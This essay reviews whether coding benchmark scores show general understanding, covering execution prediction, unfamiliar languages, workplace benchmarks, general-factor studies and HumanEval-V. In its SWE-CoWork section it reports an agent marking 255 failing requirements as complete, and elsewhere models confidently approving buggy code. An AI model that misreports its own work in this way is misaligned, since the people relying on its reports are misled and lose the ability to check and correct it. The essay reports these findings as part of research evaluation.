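The function takes the letters of a word in turn, counting from zero, and puts even-numbered letters at the front of the result and odd-numbered ones at the end. For the input "code", the result grows from "c" to "co", then "dco", then "dcoe", which is the answer to the first question. For the second question, the model would be given "dcoe" and have to recover "code".

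Strong models now do very well on short items. In *TREAT* (2025), a set of reliability tests for code models, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97.0% on predicting inputs and outputs in Python and Java, and GPT-5 made no mistakes in Java. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.8%, while GPT-3.5 and several small models often scored below 50%.

Some of the remaining errors may have little to do with understanding. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examined a model that Meta had trained partly on records of program execution. The model predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but accounted for 73% of its errors. Tokens often span several letters, so a model might follow the program correctly and then write the string incorrectly.

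Longer executions are much harder for models to predict. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has four questions, which the models had to answer without running any code. For example, one program reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. The model must predict the final total for a string of 5 characters (9) and for one of 1,002 characters (251,502). It must also give the values of three variables partway through the longer run and again just after the loop ends. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

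| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, shorter run | 93.0 | 46.2 | 91.5 | 82.0 |
| Output, longer run | 77.0 | 32.9 | 71.0 | 44.2 |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5 | 7.8 | 52.8 | 16.5 |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 14.5 |

The gap between the first two columns gives premise 2 some support. GPT-5.6 Sol often can't immediately tell what a program does, but it frequently succeeds when it can work through the steps, so the steps seem to matter.

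The meaning of the falling scores is less clear. Few programmers could track three variables through 1,002 rounds of a loop by hand without a mistake, but that wouldn't show that they didn't understand the loop. They would run the program or look for a formula. The longer inputs also change the arithmetic and the path through the code, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Even a correct answer is ambiguous, because a model might have simulated the program, found a formula or recognised a well-known algorithm.

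A model's errors about execution matter in practice when it checks its own work. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) describes models that predict how a program would run without running it, and confidently approve code that contains bugs. REval, another test of execution prediction, includes a score that penalises a model for correctly answering a later question, such as what the program outputs, after failing an earlier one that the answer depends on, such as what value a variable holds partway through.

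One experiment suggests that predicting a program's execution and repairing software are fairly separate skills. When Meta's researchers added records of running Python programs to the training of a model with 8 billion parameters, its score on CRUXEval's output questions rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while the version trained without those records scored 18.6%. A sceptic can argue that the model was fixing bugs without much grasp of what code does, since a large gain in that grasp didn't help it fix more. But perhaps CRUXEval mostly measures how carefully a model keeps track of a program's state, which is only a small part of what programmers mean by understanding code. The experiment can't settle this, and a model that solves fewer than one task in five may be failing for other reasons.

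Coding agents complicate the question further because they can run the code. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated 6,840 programming tasks. In some of them, the model had to edit only the blocks of code that would run, and identifying those blocks meant following a loop for up to 200 steps. Models without tools became less accurate as the number of steps grew. Agents stayed close to perfect, often by running the relevant code and reading the result. That seems a poor reason to deny that they understood the task, because an agent has to work out what it needs to learn before it can run the right code, and a competent engineer would also run it.

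### Programming in unfamiliar languages

Chollet's definition of intelligence calls for testing models on tasks they have had little practice with. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to this by using programming languages that hardly anyone writes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asked five models to solve 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and a program in Shakespeare is written as the script of a play. The models received full documentation for each language.

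The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and error messages after each. Adding three solved examples to the documentation raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. A perfect score in Python therefore doesn't show that a model can express the same algorithm in any language whose manual it has just read.

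This gap doesn't show that the models failed to understand the algorithms. Familiarity with a language matters a great deal, but some of the gap comes from how awkward these languages are to write in. Their designers made them that way on purpose, and a good Python programmer with a Brainfuck manual would also struggle. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) also uses odd languages, but ones in which people solve problems for fun. It tests 14 open-weight models on 92 tasks from five programming games, each with its own small instruction set. The model receives a complete description of the instructions but no worked solutions. In one game the only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. The model therefore has to work out how to add a and b by subtracting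 b from zero to get −b, then subtracting −b from a. Other games involve wiring circuits from a single type of logic gate, writing programs for several processors that run at once, and drawing patterns with a program stored in the same memory as the picture.

The best model, Google's Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 of the 92 tasks at the first attempt and 56 within five attempts, with feedback after each failure. Nine of the 14 models solved fewer than a quarter even with the retries, and none completed a drawing task. Models trained to reason at length before answering solved 31.9% on average, while those specialised in code solved 13.4%. If coding skill in familiar languages were mostly general reasoning, the code specialists should have done better. But the comparison is rough because the groups also differ in size and training.

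In the one-instruction game, 89% of first attempts never ran because the game's software couldn't read them. Across all five games, only about half of such failures came from misusing the language. In 39%, the model used up its limit of 4,096 tokens on reasoning and returned no program, and in 11% it put the program in the wrong format. A higher token limit might have produced noticeably better scores.

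Pola and colleagues also tried to separate bad plans from bad execution. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rate the plan and the code of each unsolved attempt from 0 to 3, and gave solved tasks full marks for both. Both judges rated plans above code on average in every game, which suggests that models often had a workable idea but couldn't implement it in the new language. But the judges disagreed about where the gap was large and whether it was wider for reasoning models or code specialists. The tested models were small, between 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

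### Passing tests and doing acceptable work

Premise 1 concerns understanding instructions, but most coding benchmarks supply instructions far more complete than a colleague would write. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and its benchmark tests whether they can cope with informal ones. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover what a maintainer would want before accepting a change, including things the request doesn't mention. For instance, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the model should fix both.

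Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. All three had scored higher on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and fewer strict criteria. The score is a weighted total of many criteria, and a solution that fails any essential one gets zero, so 45.5% is not the share of tasks completed. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has a commercial interest in how customers compare such tools. The maintainers' criteria also cover design and taste, and a change that ignores a project's conventions can still be well reasoned.

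*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to work out its instructions by questioning people, reading workplace records and resolving contradictions before it writes the software. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new functionality but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

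The agents failed partly because they asked too few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 usually put its first question to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. But even when the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra every requirement at the start, it finished only 8 assignments, though it passed nearly 79% of the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 also reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them failed their tests, which suggests that it did not fully understand its own code.

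The completion rates understate the agents' ability, because an assignment counts only if every test passes. A model that met each of 50 independent requirements 95% of the time would complete only about 8% of its assignments (0.95^50). The assignments are also large. Their reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, and the agents had eight hours for each assignment. Few human engineers would finish many of them within that limit. The colleagues are also simulated by a language model, which may answer questions differently from real people.

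Both benchmarks show construct underrepresentation, meaning they test only part of comprehension, more than false passes. A model that passes a fully specified task may well have understood the specification. But the pass is weak evidence that the model could work out what someone wanted from a vague request, which is a large part of what people mean by comprehension at work.

### Problems with no stored answer

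The best reply is that current models solve problems whose answers they can't have memorised. For example, Balepur and colleagues generated tasks with a program that built each codebase from random functions, so neither the tasks nor their solutions existed during the models' training. Agents had to make changes such as removing unused functions or passing a new value through a chain of functions, sometimes editing 200 functions. They were near-perfect on most tasks, and their accuracy slipped only when a request contained a great many separate instructions. A stored solution like Model A's can't explain these results, although practice with the same types of edit probably helped.

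Less artificial tasks, such as the contest problems that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved, give similar results. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of a new set of 113 tasks from the start-up Datacurve when it was released, sixteen points ahead of the next model. The tasks involve open-source projects, whose code the models have probably read, so this is weaker evidence. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) has a single job, redesigning the collaboration feature of a crash-prone document editor. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. One job, scored by the benchmark's publisher, can't establish that the model matches senior engineers in general. But the job was evidently not routine, since patching the existing code would not have been enough and the next-best model scored only 63.

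*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that models can solve new problems without reasoning. On its account, the model proposes likely programs from statistical patterns, and an independent checker, such as a compiler or a set of tests, confirms which are correct. Code would then be a special case in which good guesses are enough because they are easy to check.

The argument has some force for pass@100, or for an agent that runs the tests and tries again. Feedback more than doubled Gemma-4's score on ISA-Bench. The argument is much weaker for pass@1, where the tests run after the model has finished and so can't contribute to the program. Tests may have helped earlier by rewarding correct programs during training, but then the model has learned something that lets it solve new problems without the checker. The paper's contrasting example is a model that correctly predicts that Fermat's equation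 has no solutions but can't prove it. This example has dated quickly now that AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of long-open mathematical problems. Calling the process "statistical" describes how a model might reach its answers, but it doesn't show that the process falls short of reasoning.

So premise 3 holds reasonably well for new problems with sound tests, and poorly for the old public benchmarks. Even on new problems, agents can score highly despite limited comprehension. Balepur and colleagues gave agents two classes (bundles of related functions) and asked them to move the shared logic into a common parent class while preserving every difference. This takes few edits but a lot of careful reading, and accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew. The agents relied too much on function names and struggled with functions that differed by a single line.

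## Whether coding ability goes with other abilities

Premise 4 is that the abilities a model uses to write a passing program are general rather than specific to code. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some compare many models and check whether those that do well at coding also do well at other tasks. Others train similar models on different amounts of code and see what else improves. The comparisons mostly support premise 4, but they can't show that coding and other tasks draw on the same ability. The training experiments come closer to testing whether they do, but their results are more mixed.

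### How to extract a general factor

A comparison starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale the columns to the same average and spread, then compute the correlation between every pair. Suppose they get these invented figures:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.40 |
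| Visual puzzles | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. In 1904, Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general factor explained it. Factor analysis fits a number to each test, called its loading, so that multiplying two tests' loadings gives their correlation. Here, loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.5 for visual puzzles fit exactly (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40). With real data the fit is only approximate.

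The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. That share is 81% for coding, 64% for mathematics and 25% for visual puzzles, or 57% on average. A paper could truthfully report a general factor that explains most of the variance in this table, even though the factor leaves three quarters of the variance in visual puzzles unexplained.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variance. In this table, the first component captures 69%, compared with 57% from the other method, because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Even with three completely unrelated tests, the first component would capture 33%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

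### How strong the factor is in language models

Among people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in a set of mental tests. It is stronger in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor. They included no coding benchmark, but they remark that HumanEval might count as a test of specialised knowledge, unlike their reasoning tests.

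Later studies did include coding. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed models not yet trained to follow instructions. The first component of the models' test scores was roughly an average of all eight tests. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three captured about 97% of the variance, so there was only a little room for a separate programming skill.

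In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that LiveCodeBench had a loading of 0.926 on the general factor, the second highest of their ten benchmarks. A graduate-level science test had the highest, at 0.943, and a mathematics contest had 0.870. The general factor thus accounts for about 86% of the variance in LiveCodeBench scores (0.926 squared). If coding were an isolated skill, its loading should be much lower.

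*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found one dominant dimension. Zhu's data are the most recent. They come from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and the same model at different reasoning settings appears as separate entries.

| Study | Models | Tests | Coding tests | Variance explained by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | None | 66% (factor) |
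| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | HumanEval | Nearly 80% (component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | HumanEval | 90% (component) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | LiveCodeBench, SciCode, Terminal-Bench | 75% (factor) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | SciCode, two versions of Terminal-Bench | 79% (component) |

These samples overlap, since they draw on many of the same public models and tests, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

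Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. That is some evidence of discriminant validity, but the difference is small. A coding benchmark predicts models' rankings in mathematics almost as well as their rankings on another coding benchmark.

### Why a strong factor need not be a shared ability

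Factor analysis can't identify what the factor is. The loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in the invented table could be correlations with a general reasoning ability or, equally, with the amount of computing power used to train each model. The table would look the same even if the three skills had nothing in common except their dependence on computing power.

Across phones of the past fifteen years, for example, camera quality probably correlates strongly with storage space. Newer and more expensive phones have more of both because customers want both and manufacturers have learned to supply them, not because a better camera creates more storage.

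Larger language models and those trained with more computing power tend to do better across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9).

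The best test of how much size explains is in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which covers 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after adjusting for parameter count. The thesis concludes that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for scale. That seems too strong, because 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. But parameter count is only one aspect of scale, and the adjustment doesn't account for the amount and quality of training data, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

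Release date causes a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 entries, the margin of error on that drop includes zero, so it's hard to say how much of the factor is a time trend.

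Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on each of four tests of work-like tasks, such as professional assignments and banking workflows. Release date and basic facts about model size explained 46% of the variance, while a model's average score on the other eleven tests explained 77%. So benchmark scores contain a good deal of information that date and size don't. But the eleven tests included the other three work-like ones, and Zhu didn't try predicting from coding scores alone.

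Even a factor that remained after all these adjustments could come from what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them and developers fund the work on each.

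Only in the deep world should we expect a model's other abilities to improve when its developer concentrates on one. Epoch AI found a small second component that gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for instance by operating a computer or working in a simulated company. It gives negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. Those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

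This is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong. The second component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The first component also explained only about half the variance in this larger and more varied set of benchmarks, compared with two thirds or more in the studies above.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. However, the second group contains just four models. By then most leading models were also close to the maximum on HumanEval and similar tests, and correlations shrink when scores are nearly the same. The analysis is worth repeating with harder tests.

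### Visual tests and the general factor

Most of these studies provide almost no evidence about vision. Ilić and Gignac included no visual or spatial tests, which is partly why they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it. The strong factor in the table above is therefore based on text tests.

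In one of the few direct comparisons, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten multimodal models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver works out which shape completes a grid. Scores on the picture version were almost uncorrelated with the models' average scores on 11 standard benchmarks (r = 0.09). Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved about 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%.

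A near-zero correlation is what one would expect if skill with pictures were largely separate, but this one comes from only ten models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The researchers also had to turn off step-by-step reasoning for two of the models, which were using up their whole output limit on it. When they combined this test with two others, in both text and picture versions, the overall score correlated 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. So the near-zero result applies to one kind of visual puzzle and may not hold for visual tasks in general.

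*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's single capability score, gives each model one number, which predicts most benchmark scores well. But the paper acknowledges that one model might be better at coding and another at multimodal understanding, in which case no single number could describe both models correctly.

### What training on code improves

If coding draws on general abilities, then training a model on code should improve its other abilities too. Researchers can test this by varying the amount of code in the training data while keeping the model's size and design the same, which largely avoids the problem of shared causes.

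In the best-known experiment, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on text alone or on text and code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a model that would have scored 50 on reasoning without code scored about 54 at best with it. Coding performance rose twelvefold, but from a very low base, since models trained on text alone can barely program.

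Reasoning was best when code made up about a quarter of the data. Knowledge scores fell as code replaced text, because code contains few facts.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen examined which tasks benefit from training on code in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). They trained one set of models with code in place of some of the text, and another with code added to the full text, so that any harm in the second set couldn't simply be due to missing text. A larger share of code helped with mathematics and with translating sentences into a formal notation, which resemble programming in having exact rules and structured answers. It could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar or word structure, and on tasks that require knowledge of the world.

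These models were small, and they learned from code by predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning is closer to practising problem-solving than this is, because the model attempts a problem, software checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely.

NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used this method on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training them first on mathematics problems only and then on coding problems only. The mathematics stage raised their LiveCodeBench scores by 6.8 and 5.8 percentage points respectively. The coding stage improved coding further, with little or no loss in mathematics. If premise 4 were true, we would expect mathematics to improve as well. Perhaps the models had less left to gain in mathematics because they had just trained on it at length.

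*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model in one area improves its performance in others, across six areas. Models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained in one of the other areas, but mostly improved at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on those tasks themselves. The researchers connect this to the models' earlier training, which included a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less of the rest. If they are right, further training in one area helps bring out skills a model already has in another, but does less to create new ones.

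Transfer can fail even within programming. After training on records of program execution, Meta's model became much better at predicting what programs do, but no better at repairing software. Overall, training on code seems to help modestly with mathematics and formal reasoning, with small or negative effects elsewhere. None of these experiments tested whether it helps with images. They also used models far smaller than today's best, which may transfer skills more widely. The leading companies rarely publish comparisons of this kind.

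### Task length in different domains

Correlations show whether models rank in the same order on two tests, but not whether they are equally good at both. Models could rank identically at coding and at using a graphical interface even if all of them were excellent at coding and poor at using the interface. Researchers need a common scale to compare levels of ability across the two tests.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model can complete with 50% probability. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that horizons on software and research tasks had doubled about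 every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

It then estimated horizons from benchmarks in other fields. The best models of the time had broadly similar horizons, of around an hour or more, in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were up to about 100 times shorter. One benchmark of computer use, OSWorld, consists of simple jobs in ordinary desktop programs. People completed about 73% of them and typically needed just under two minutes, according to Epoch AI, while the best systems then completed a little over 40%.

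Those scores are old, and models have become much better at using computers since. A 100-fold gap is between six and seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four to seven months, computer use would be roughly two to four years behind software. That is still a large difference between two kinds of desk work, and someone who knew only the software figure would have badly overestimated the computer-use figure.

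Vision accounts for only part of the gap, because operating a computer also requires precise clicking, recovery from mistakes and suitable software for connecting the model to the screen. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. Models did fairly well on questions about videos, perhaps because a model, unlike a person, doesn't have to sit through the whole video.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its current page on the measure, reports similar exponential growth in other domains but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It also cautions that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do every job that fills a working day.

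### Coding as a predictor

Of the four readings of the coding argument, the evidence best supports the view that coding scores predict other abilities. A model that is much better at coding than another will very probably be better at mathematics and science questions too. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of weaker models, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction. This is less surprising given that some of the agent tasks involved writing commands or database queries. Predictions from coding scores don't depend on why the abilities go together. They are less reliable for two models released in the same month, for visual tasks, and for a model whose developer has concentrated on code.

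The evidence gives weaker support to the view that coding is a sample of general intelligence. Coding benchmarks have high loadings, so they represent fairly well what text benchmarks measure, but text benchmarks are a narrow selection. The comparisons can't test whether coding is necessary for general intelligence, because nearly all capable models have trained on code. But they count against coding being sufficient, since training on code brings limited gains elsewhere, and models that could handle an hour of programming often failed at two minutes of clicking through menus.

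## HumanEval-V: programming tasks stated in diagrams

HumanEval-V tests image understanding and programming together. Each task gives the model a diagram and the opening lines of a Python function, and the model has to work out from the diagram what the function should do. Few of the model comparisons above include images, and those that do test the two skills separately.

Zhang and colleagues built HumanEval-V because the pictures in an earlier benchmark, MMCode, mattered very little. MMCode, released in 2024, contains about 3,500 illustrated problems from programming contests. Models did almost as well on the text alone as on the text and images together, because most of the problems describe in words what the picture shows. A good MMCode score is therefore evidence of programming skill but very weak evidence of visual ability.

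One problem from the contest site Codeforces asks for the most compact way to stack a set of books. The picture shows one possible arrangement, but the text gives the sizes of the books and the rules for stacking them, so a model doesn't need the picture to solve the problem.

### Building the tasks

Zhang and colleagues collected problems from contest sites and the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. They rejected a problem if its picture wasn't needed, if the picture showed only text (an error message, for instance), or if it made sense only with a long explanation. Fewer than 5% of the contest problems passed. For the first version of the benchmark, they kept 40 problems out of thousands.

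They then changed the rules of each problem, redrew its picture and cut the text to a minimum, partly so that a model couldn't pass by recalling a published solution. One Codeforces problem, for example, involves shrinking a grid by a given factor. In the new version, the function receives a grid of numbers and returns a smaller grid, and the model must infer the rule from drawn examples. The rule is that each 2-by-2 block shrinks to its smallest number. With made-up numbers, the grid

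```
3 8 5 1
6 4 7 2
9 5 2 6
7 8 4 3
```

should become

```
3 1
5 2
```

Reading the numbers off the drawing takes only perception. Noticing that they belong in blocks, and that the smallest one survives, is visual reasoning.

Most tasks have variants. In a variant of the grid task, the blocks are 3 by 3. Another task shows a five-pointed star and asks whether two of its points should be connected, and its variant shows a six-pointed star. The opening lines of the function are the same for both stars, so the model can tell them apart only by looking at the picture. Variants brought the first version of the benchmark to 108 tasks, and a later version grew from 100 original tasks to 253.

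The programs are simple. In the first version, the reference solutions average about 16 statements, including imports, and Zhang and colleagues aimed for the difficulty of HumanEval and MBPP. A failure is therefore more likely to come from misreading the diagram than from the coding, though this isn't guaranteed.

Each task has about ten tests on average. Together they achieve full statement and branch coverage of the reference solution, meaning they run every line and take every "if" both ways at least once. This is a sensible standard, but coverage is measured on the correct program, so wrong programs can still pass, as some did on HumanEval. That is probably less of a risk here, because a program based on a misread rule will usually give wrong answers for many inputs.

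To check that the pictures were necessary, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the first version of the benchmark without them, and it solved none of the tasks. On the larger version, five proprietary models also scored zero when given only the opening lines of each function. This dependence on the pictures is the main improvement over MMCode.

### Two lines on a circle

None of the 19 models in the first round of tests solved Zhang and colleagues' opening example. Its diagram shows a circle with numbered positions around the edge and lines between them. The function must take the end positions of two lines and report whether the lines intersect. The diagram also contains clues to what counts as intersecting, which includes meeting outside the circle as well as crossing inside it.

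This task adapts an easier contest problem, in which the numbers run clockwise, as on a clock face, and only crossings inside the circle count. Zhang and colleagues examined the failures and found that models had assumed clockwise numbering and answered the original problem.

In a simplified example, a circle has eight evenly spaced positions, numbered clockwise from 1 to 8, with one line from 1 to 3 and another from 4 to 7. Under the contest rule, two lines cross if exactly one end of the second lies between the ends of the first. Neither 4 nor 7 lies between 1 and 3, so the lines do not cross.

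If meeting outside the circle also counts, the lines meet unless they are parallel. On this circle, two lines are parallel only if the sums of their end numbers are equal or differ by 8. Here the sums are 4 and 11, so the lines would meet if extended.

The order of the numbers also matters. A line from 1 to 2 would cross a line from 5 to 6 if the numbers ran 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8 around the circle, but not if they ran in order, as on a clock. Either rule takes only a few lines of code once the programmer knows it and the order of the numbers.

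Model A, which recalled its answer to the sorting task, would make the same kind of mistake, which makes the cause harder to identify. A model may have misread the labels on the circle, or it may have made little use of the picture because the text resembled something in its training data.

### Scores and versions

HumanEval-V has appeared in three easily confused versions under the same name. The third is the journal article by Zhang and colleagues, published online in May 2026.

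| Version | Tasks | Models | Headline pass@1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 108 | 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18.5%, GPT-4o 13.0% |
| February 2025 | 253 | 22, plus o1 and QVQ | o1 40.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.8% |
| May 2026 | 253 | 27 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.8%, Pixtral 124B 21.3% |

In the first version, which had 108 tasks, 18.5% is 20 tasks and 13.0% is 14. GPT-4o reached 36.4% with ten attempts per task. None of the 14 open-weight models exceeded 4% on the first attempt.

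Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score doubled between the first two versions, but this doesn't measure progress, because the second version used different tasks, a later release of the model and different instructions. The first prompt only asked for the function, and the model could write at most 1,024 tokens. The later prompts warned that the opening lines didn't contain the whole problem and told the model to study how the picture related to the inputs and outputs. Some also asked for a step-by-step analysis before the code.

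OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight QVQ both reason at length before answering, but according to Zhang and colleagues, both often failed to identify the rule in the diagram. QVQ scored only 19.0%, but in 35% of cases it produced no valid program within its 20,000-token limit, so its score is a poor measure of how well it understood the diagrams.

Tasks involving transformations or repeated calculations were among the harder ones. When five proprietary models described the diagrams and GPT-4o wrote code from their descriptions, the success rate on these tasks was only about 32% within three attempts. The models had particular trouble with spirals, zigzags, circular arrangements, and stacking and splitting shapes.

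Tasks that look harder to a person were not generally harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues compared success rates with the number of separate paths through the reference program and the length of a human-written description of the diagram. Neither measure was closely related to success, except at the extreme end. They conclude that models lack basic visual abilities and can fail at tasks that people find trivial.

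The tasks may well be easy, but HumanEval-V reports no human pass rate. The evidence that they are easy comes mostly from the people who made them, who were postgraduate computer science students with at least four years of Python experience. Other people could find the tasks harder than their creators did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most of the tasks, scoring 36.8%, but without a human score we can't tell how far it fell short of a typical beginner.

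The benchmark also has only 253 tasks. At that size, a score near 37% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so o1's lead of 3.8 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be chance. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because the variants are not fully independent of the tasks they came from, although models' success rates often differed considerably between an original task and its variants.

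### A newer result

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well over a year old when the journal article came out. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for newer models. STEP3-VL-10B, an open-weight model with about 10 billion parameters, scored 66.1% on HumanEval-V, roughly twice as high as four other open-weight models of similar size. The table also shows their scores on LiveCodeBench, which has no images, and on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

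| Model | HumanEval-V | LiveCodeBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP3-VL-10B | 66.1 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| MiMo-VL-RL (7B) | 32.0 | 39.7 | 79.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 29.3 | 22.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking (8B) | 26.9 | 51.1 | 78.5 |
| InternVL-3.5 (8B) | 24.3 | 45.9 | 76.8 |

STEP3-VL-10B comes first in all three columns, as one would expect if a general ability affected all three scores. But among the other four models, skill at coding from text was a poor guide to skill at coding from diagrams. Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored more than twice as high as GLM-4.6V-Flash on ordinary coding problems but slightly lower on those with diagrams. Four models are far too few to establish a pattern, and gaps of two or three points on HumanEval-V mean little.

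It isn't clear why STEP3-VL-10B did so much better. Its lead on MathVista is only about one point, and it did worse than GLM-4.6V-Flash on all three counting tests, so a large general improvement in visual perception seems unlikely. It is much better at coding than the other four models, which may have helped. Its reinforcement learning on geometry, charts and puzzles may also have helped, as may its limit of 65,536 tokens for reasoning and answering. Contamination is also possible, since HumanEval-V had been public for over a year.

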